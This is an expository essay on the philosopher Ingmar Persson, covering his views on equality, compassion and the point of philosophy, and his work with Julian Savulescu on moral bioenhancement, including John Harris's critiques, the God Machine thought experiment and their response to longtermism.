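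Distributing money and pleasure equally might not remove every unjustifiable inequality. In *The Meaning of Life, Equality and Eternity*, Persson and Savulescu (2019) argue that a life has meaning if someone spends it intentionally producing value for themselves or others. Some people manage this better than others because of factors beyond their control, so Persson and Savulescu consider these inequalities unjustifiable too.

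### Action and compassion

*Reasons in Action* (2019) covers the steps from weighing reasons to deciding and acting. Persson takes desires to be physical states that make things happen because of how the agent thinks of them. He doesn't appeal to special acts of will or to a kind of causation that only agents have. This view fits his account of direct responsibility.

In *Morality from Compassion* (2021), Persson takes up Schopenhauer's idea that compassion is the basis of morality. Persson explained in 2022 how they differ. Schopenhauer thought that people who see through the separateness of individuals will recognise the same will to live in everyone, which makes compassion a sort of extended egoism. Persson instead tries to weaken egoism through his argument about personal identity. Both think self-concern is very hard to overcome.

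### Philosophy as self-expression

In *Out of the World* (2021), Persson asks whether philosophy has a point of its own, apart from income, fame or amusement. The obvious candidate is a rational consensus on the answers to philosophical problems, but he had argued in the 2018 essay that philosophers won't reach one. When researchers found reliable methods for studying some part of the world, that part became a separate science, and philosophers kept the questions for which nobody had an agreed method. Philosophers also can't take anything for granted, so someone can always doubt a premise. Typically a strong intuition, for instance that there is a world outside our minds, conflicts with a strong argument for doubting it.

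Persson accepts that philosophers have made progress by drawing finer distinctions. But more precise theories may only give philosophers more to disagree about, whereas a more precise measurement gets us closer to an object's real weight.

When arguments don't settle a question, other factors must determine which view a philosopher takes. Persson mentions wishful thinking, conformity and the influence of supervisors, and, for more independent thinkers, personality. The point of philosophising can then be to express that personality and so help philosophers know themselves. It does this best if they work on many different problems, and they may also reach conclusions they can live by.

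According to Olson, Persson sees himself as introverted, calm and seldom impulsive, with a deflationary view of human efforts to understand and control the world that inclines him to scepticism and pessimism. He connects these traits with his denial that the self or desert has any deep reality, his egalitarianism, and his doubts that people can meet the demands of reason and morality.

Persson concludes that his project failed. In his 2022 essay he says that he hasn't found answers that all rational people must accept, can't fully trace the influence of his own personality, and can't live by his conclusions. Persson (2024), in *Filosofin som livsmedel* ("Philosophy as Food"), adds that working out a philosophy of life takes so long that little time remains for living by it. But *Out of the World* ends more happily, with Persson saying that he has at least found out who he is and feels free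 to spend his time on another passion, unspoilt nature.

Olson agrees that arguments often don't settle what philosophers believe, but doubts that personality explains it. Most people are introverted in some situations and extroverted in others, so their traits may not be stable enough to explain their views. He thinks the theories in fashion when a philosopher is forming views, and the people the philosopher meets, matter more. Persson allows for such influences too, so they disagree mainly about how much each factor matters. Persson's evidence is weak, since it comes from one person's view of himself. The traits also leave much unexplained. As Olson notes, Persson is as certain as he can be of anything that pain is bad in itself, and a sceptical temperament doesn't explain why he makes this exception.

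Olson's other main objection is that the strict demands of *Inclusive Ethics* don't matter to people who don't want to meet them. He compares them to the rules of Laestadianism, a Lutheran revival movement, which don't matter to him because he has no wish to live as a Laestadian. The comparison is a little unfair, because most people already care somewhat about others' suffering. But few want to care equally about every possible being.

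### Is moral philosophy pointless?

Disagreement is a particular problem for moral philosophers because a morality is supposed to hold for everyone. In the 2018 essay, Persson complained that they had produced many rival systems and no agreed way to choose between them. He also doubted that their work had made any noteworthy difference to public morality during his forty or so years in the subject. He suggested, for example, that people came to accept human equality because trade, technology, contraception and better legal systems put more people in a position to demand consideration. He thought it fortunate that the public couldn't follow most moral philosophy, since the disagreements might have weakened people's motivation to behave well.

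Persson takes up both complaints in his chapter in Crisp, Persson and Savulescu (2026), *What Is the Point of Moral Philosophy?* The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *New book* says that the volume grew out of a conference in May 2022 and that his arguments are its starting point. The contributors also discuss whether the truth about ethics might be too strange for most people to believe or too demanding to act on. Jeff McMahan responds directly to Persson's scepticism, and Savulescu maintains that the point of moral philosophy is to direct how we should live and act. Frances Kamm (2025), in *Some Points of Moral Philosophy and Obstacles They May Create*, considers how the aims of moral philosophy may conflict with influencing public policy. Persson briefly replies to his critics in the last chapter.

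In 2018 he had also suggested that, without a consensus, moral philosophers could work out a position that suits them, try to live by it, and campaign for it among like-minded people. Peter Singer, who contributes the chapter "Changing Lives", is the obvious example. His *Animal Liberation* (1975) helped start the modern animal movement, although philosophers still disagree about what we owe to animals. This counts against Persson's claim that moral philosophy has had no noticeable influence on the public, but it supports his hope that campaigning can work even when the arguments are inconclusive.

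## How did he come to work with Julian Savulescu, and what did they propose?

Julian Savulescu is an Australian philosopher who trained in medicine and neuroscience. He discovered practical ethics through Peter Singer's lectures and later studied with Parfit. His main subject is human enhancement, the use of science to improve people's abilities and dispositions as well as to cure disease.

### How the collaboration began

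It is unclear how the two met. In Emilian Mihailov's *Interview with Julian Săvulescu* (2013), Savulescu credits Parfit and Jeff McMahan with supporting his career but doesn't mention Persson. On his University of Gothenburg page, Persson describes their shared project without explaining how it started.

Savulescu told Mihailov that he became interested in enhancement at an Australian genetics institute, then wrote about doping in sport, and turned to cognitive enhancement after he came to Oxford. The earliest joint paper listed on Persson's page is "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement", from 2008. By about 2010, Persson and Savulescu had also written about embryo research and "moral transhumanism", and had written a chapter called "Unfit for the Future?". They reused that title for their 2012 book.

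According to a note to their *Reply to commentators on Unfit for the Future* (2014), they met and discussed the responses, Persson drafted the article, and Savulescu commented and redrafted. They may have divided the work differently on the book.

### The 2008 argument

The 2008 paper appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, alongside one on moral enhancement by the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, date the debate from these two papers and review 85 publications that discuss the idea. The bioethicist John Harris became Persson and Savulescu's most persistent critic. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims in which they summarised their argument:

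1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, increasingly enables small groups or even individuals to harm millions of people.
3. In a population as large as ours, some people will want to do this unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
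5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to this badness until we find and apply effective moral enhancement.

The argument depends on the size of the world's population. If one person in ten million wanted to kill as many others as possible, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people. They would be a limited threat as long as mass killing required an army, but a much greater one if each of them could make a lethal virus.

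Harris took Persson and Savulescu to want cognitive enhancement put on hold. Fenton objected in *The perils of failing to enhance* that moral enhancement depends on scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement could accelerate. Gordon and Ragonese later raised the same objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) answered that they had called progress worse only "in one respect". They wanted scientists to pursue both kinds of enhancement, since it would be incoherent to call moral bioenhancement urgent and then hold up the research it needs.

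They went further in another paper and speculated that technological development became worse *all things considered* around the middle of the twentieth century, when states acquired the means to destroy the world. They thought it would remain so as long as people couldn't handle those means responsibly.

### Why harming is easier than benefiting

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu gave the example of the previous year's Virginia Tech shooting, in which Seung-Hui Cho killed 32 people in a couple of minutes. They said it is almost never possible to save 32 lives as quickly. Harris called this absurd. He cited Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight with 290 people aboard, and probably saved them all. Harris added that vaccines save millions, and go on saving people year after year.

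Persson and Savulescu replied that Schuringa could save those people only because someone else had put them in danger. Anyone with a car in a city could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but most of us will never have the chance to save as many. As for vaccines, the World Health Organization needed ten years and the cooperation of every country to eradicate smallpox, while a group that released the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic much faster.

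They admit that most people in rich countries could fairly easily save about 1,350 lives by donating to the best aid agencies over a lifetime. But they argue that donors can't take all the credit, because they can do this only thanks to global inequality and the work of the people who built the agencies. They also say a fair comparison would include imaginary "harm agencies" that offered killing just as cheaply. This reply is less convincing, because the opportunity to save lives is real whoever deserves the credit.

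The general explanation is better. A living body survives only while a great many conditions hold, and removing any one of them can kill it. It is therefore easier to destroy a body than to preserve it, which requires protecting all of those conditions.

Persson and Savulescu also claim that killing someone does more harm than saving her would do good, because one killing is enough to take away her whole future but one rescue isn't enough to secure it. This seems inconsistent with their definition of benefiting people as making them better off than they would otherwise have been. If you save a drowning swimmer and she lives another forty good years, she is better off by those forty years, which is what a killer would have taken from her. But their main argument doesn't need this claim, as long as opportunities to destroy are more common and easier to use.

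Persson and Savulescu call the extreme case *ultimate harm*, an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. No one can do an equivalent amount of good, because no one can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. Harris objected that if a madman can destroy the world in an instant, someone else can save it just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu replied that this saves the world only until the next madman or asteroid. In 2011 they listed artificial intelligence, biological weapons, nanotechnology and cyberterrorism among the technologies that might give millions of people the power to destroy life on Earth, but they did not discuss artificial intelligence.

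### *Unfit for the Future*

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu thought the danger came mainly from a few malicious people. *Unfit for the Future* (2012) adds problems that ordinary, fairly decent people cause together, above all climate change.

Sotala (2012) explains in *Book review* that the sense of fairness that evolved in small groups makes people willing to make sacrifices for those they know, but climate change requires sacrifices that benefit everyone. One difficulty is the "tragedy of the commons". If herders share a pasture, each gains by adding another cow, though they all lose when the grass runs out. Herders in a village can see who is cheating and pressure them, but billions of people emit greenhouse gases, one person's share makes almost no difference, and many of the victims are far away or not yet born.

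The book is also about politics. The bookseller Akademika lists chapters on liberal democracy, authoritarianism and the environment, with moral enhancement last, as a "possible way-out".

Some of the premises build on Persson's earlier work. One chapter is about responsibility for failing to give aid, and Persson had published papers on the act-omission doctrine in 2004 and 2007. The bias towards the near future, which he had analysed in *The Retreat of Reason*, helps to explain why people neglect dangers that develop slowly. Harris thought that the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them presupposes the act-omission doctrine, which would be awkward for Persson, who rejects it. Persson and Savulescu replied that their argument doesn't commit them to the doctrine, because the claim is about what people can do and leaves open whether harming is worse than failing to help.

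Persson and Savulescu think moral education and social reform probably can't change people's motivation fast enough on their own, so scientists should also look for biomedical methods to use alongside them, not in place of moral education. In their 2011 reply, they point out that people have improved very little morally since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with how far technology has advanced.

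They consider altruism and a sense of justice the core moral dispositions, and argue that both have a biological basis. Identical twins tend to have a similar sense of justice, and women are generally more altruistic than men, according to research they cite by the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen. So one form of moral bioenhancement might make men more like women in empathy and aggression. The comparison of the sexes is weak evidence of a biological basis, because parents and schools also treat boys and girls differently. Even if a disposition is partly biological, it may not be possible to alter it safely.

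In 2008 Persson and Savulescu thought that biomedical treatment of moral dispositions was possible "only to a very small extent". In 2011 they added that it would take time to develop, "quite possibly too much time". In *"Ethical Minefields" and the Voice of Common Sense*, an interview by Protopapadakis (2018), Savulescu gives the example of Ritalin, a drug already in use. He says that it reduces impulsive aggression in people with ADHD and helps them wait for larger rewards, so it increases their autonomy.

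### Would better reasoning be enough?

Harris thinks the reliable methods of moral enhancement are the old ones, such as upbringing and education, together with general cognitive enhancement. Racists, for example, typically hold false beliefs, which evidence can correct. Over the last century, education, public disapproval and laws have greatly reduced racism without drugs. He adds that catastrophes may come from accidents and incompetence as well as from malice. Moral enhancement wouldn't make a careless technician more competent, but cognitive enhancement might. He also argues that delaying cognitive enhancement would lead to deaths that faster medical research could prevent.

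Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is dangerous and that education helps against racism. They say they claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary, not that it is sufficient. But they suspect that anti-racism often hides a xenophobia that can turn violent when resources are scarce, and mention the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

Their main reply is that more knowledge won't cure weakness of will, since a weak-willed person already knows what is right. Harris himself says that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. In *How to be Good*, he answers that a person who feels little sympathy for the global poor doesn't need more sympathy, only something like "stiffening the sinews". Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that this metaphor can only mean stronger motivation, which is what they propose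 to enhance. They don't expect sympathy to replace judgement, since people often sympathise with the suffering they can see rather than with the greatest suffering. An enhanced person would feel more sympathy *when there is reason to*.

Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument in this exchange, at least about people who know what they ought to do but don't do it. But institutions might still do more than medicine to make such people act well, for example by making the right choice cheaper or the wrong one illegal.

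### Can an intervention hit only the bad motives?

Harris also doubts that any drug could weaken bad emotions and leave good ones alone. If someone tortures a person you love, you ought to feel strong aversion to the torturer. A treatment that reduces aversion in general might remove this reaction along with racial hatred. Harris calls this a "baby and bathwater" problem and says he would welcome a precise treatment if one existed.

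Persson and Savulescu accept that some anger is necessary, and expect a stronger sense of justice to keep it in proportion to the offence. They see nothing to regret if greater altruism weakens family ties only by making people less nepotistic. They add that cognitive enhancement, which Harris supports, has risks too. These replies describe what a good treatment would do, but give little reason to think researchers can produce one. Specker and colleagues found that many writers on both sides overestimated what was feasible and paid little attention to safety and side effects. They recommended discussing treatments for specific moral pathologies rather than the enhancement of all humanity.

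### The freedom to fall

In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris infers from this that good actions have moral value only if the person could have chosen to do wrong, so if moral enhancement makes wrongdoing impossible, it also eliminates virtue.

Persson and Savulescu reply that enhancement would leave people as free as before, on either of two views of freedom. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine what they do, enhancement only changes those causes, so that people more often do what they think is good. If people are free only because nothing fully determines whether they do what they think is good, that freedom limits how effective enhancement can be.

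This argument overlooks two problems. Philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism usually still hold that some causes, such as brainwashing, make us unfree. And if freedom requires some indeterminacy, a strong enough drug might reduce it. Persson and Savulescu have a better reply. Very good people already find it psychologically impossible to do certain things, and nobody considers them less free for it. An enhanced person would act for the same reasons as these people.

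### The God Machine

In a 2012 paper in *The Monist*, Savulescu and Persson tested the value of freedom with a thought experiment that builds on a smaller one, adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In the smaller one, you consider the reasons and decide to do the right thing. Unknown to you, a mechanism in your brain would have changed your mind if you had been about to decide to do wrong, but it never had to operate. You couldn't have decided otherwise, yet you seem just as praiseworthy as someone without the mechanism, since you decided for the same reasons.

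The God Machine is a computer that does the same for everyone. It monitors people's thoughts, and if someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind without their noticing. It ignores petty theft and tax evasion because interfering with freedom is bad in itself, and only preventing something worse can justify it.

Persson and Savulescu don't consider the machine a form of moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. They doubt that anyone will ever build one, and Savulescu told Protopapadakis that he never advocated it. They use the machine to show that freedom is one value among several. The freedom to torture a child is worth very little compared with the child's suffering, and they can't see why people who are comfortable with an all-knowing God find the machine so disturbing.

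In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) draws the opposite conclusion. If the authorities secretly cancelled your passport, you would lose something even if you never tried to travel. In the same way, he argues, the machine harms people whose thoughts it never changes. Responding to a similar case, in which a person chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked, Persson and Savulescu say that the person stays freely.

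Both can be right, because you can do something freely without being free to do anything else. Persson and Savulescu already admit that the machine takes away a freedom, so the disagreement is about how much that freedom is worth. The passport example doesn't settle this, since people have good reasons to want to travel and no good reason to want to be able to murder. Pugh (2017) similarly argues in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that defenders of the freedom to fall still have to explain why it should outweigh the value of moral behaviour.

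Sparrow raises a different objection in *Better living through chemistry*. He uses Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, on which people are unfree if someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. On this view, the machine would make people unfree even if it rarely intervened. In 2016, Persson and Savulescu suggested that an elected assembly could review what the machine prevents, but they added that the machine should stop the members from permitting the torture of innocent people. This seems to make Sparrow's problem worse, since the machine would then have power over the people who are supposed to control it.

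### Should moral enhancement be compulsory?

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that if safe moral enhancements are ever developed, there are strong reasons to make them obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water. Gibson (2020) explains in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* that otherwise the people who need them most would be the least likely to take them.

The philosopher Vojin Rakić objected that compulsory moral enhancement would take away something essential to human existence and be a kind of ultimate harm. Persson and Savulescu replied that nobody has unlimited free will, and that some restrictions we never chose are good for us, such as our aversion to hurting others. Rakić answered that free will isn't a matter of degree, and that compulsion would destroy it altogether. According to Gibson, Persson and Savulescu moved away from compulsion in their later work.

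Harris had noticed a similar change. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wanted moral enhancement strong enough to "ensure" that nobody would misuse weapons of mass destruction, but by 2016 they were writing about improving people's motivation. He accuses them of retreating without realising it. He also reads them as still recommending the God Machine, but the sentence he quotes, in which they "espouse" a long and difficult method, is about moral bioenhancement.

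Harris's criticism is a serious problem for the argument about terrorism. If a single attacker could end civilisation, making most people somewhat more altruistic isn't enough. Voluntary enhancement could still do some good against climate change, because emissions fall a little whenever someone starts to care more about the future. Gibson proposes a compromise based on herd immunity. Since people partly copy one another's behaviour, enough volunteers might reduce wrongdoing even among those who refuse enhancement. That could work for common offences, but probably not for someone who plans an attack alone.

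### The later work

Persson and Savulescu kept writing together. Persson's University of Gothenburg page lists five joint papers from 2019, including "The Duty to be Morally Enhanced", and one from 2020 with Dominic Wilkinson on utilitarianism and the pandemic. Persson also wrote by himself about large-scale problems, in "Climate Change – The Hardest Moral Challenge?" (2017) and "Denialism Regarding Moral Mega-Problems", a chapter in *Value, Morality & Social Reality* (2023).

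Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, apply their old argument to the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill is optimistic about the long-term future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu grant this, but argue that people favour themselves and those close to them, and can easily do great harm to others as a side effect of pursuing small benefits for this group. Accidents will usually make things worse too, since there are more ways for things to go badly than well. The damage is often permanent, because a good life needs constant upkeep, but once someone has died, the goodness of that life stays lost without anything more happening.

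They add that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure, as MacAskill himself accepts. They think that if a catastrophic future were certain, it would be better for all human life to end painlessly before that future began.

MacAskill also suggests good values might become "locked in" and last a very long time. Persson and Savulescu doubt that concern for the distant future will be one of them, because it is too abstract to motivate most people. MacAskill says he took a long time to accept longtermism himself, and they expect people with less moral motivation to find it even harder.

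The ease of doing harm can't justify all this pessimism by itself. It has presumably always been easier to harm than to benefit, yet Persson and Savulescu assume for the sake of argument that most people today have lives worth living. Laws, customs and cooperation must have made up for much of the difference. Persson and Savulescu doubt that these can continue to do so as weapons become more powerful and resources scarcer, and they again call for moral enhancement. In 2008 they had warned about the dangers of cognitive enhancement, but they now say that it may be necessary too, so that people can better predict the consequences of their actions.
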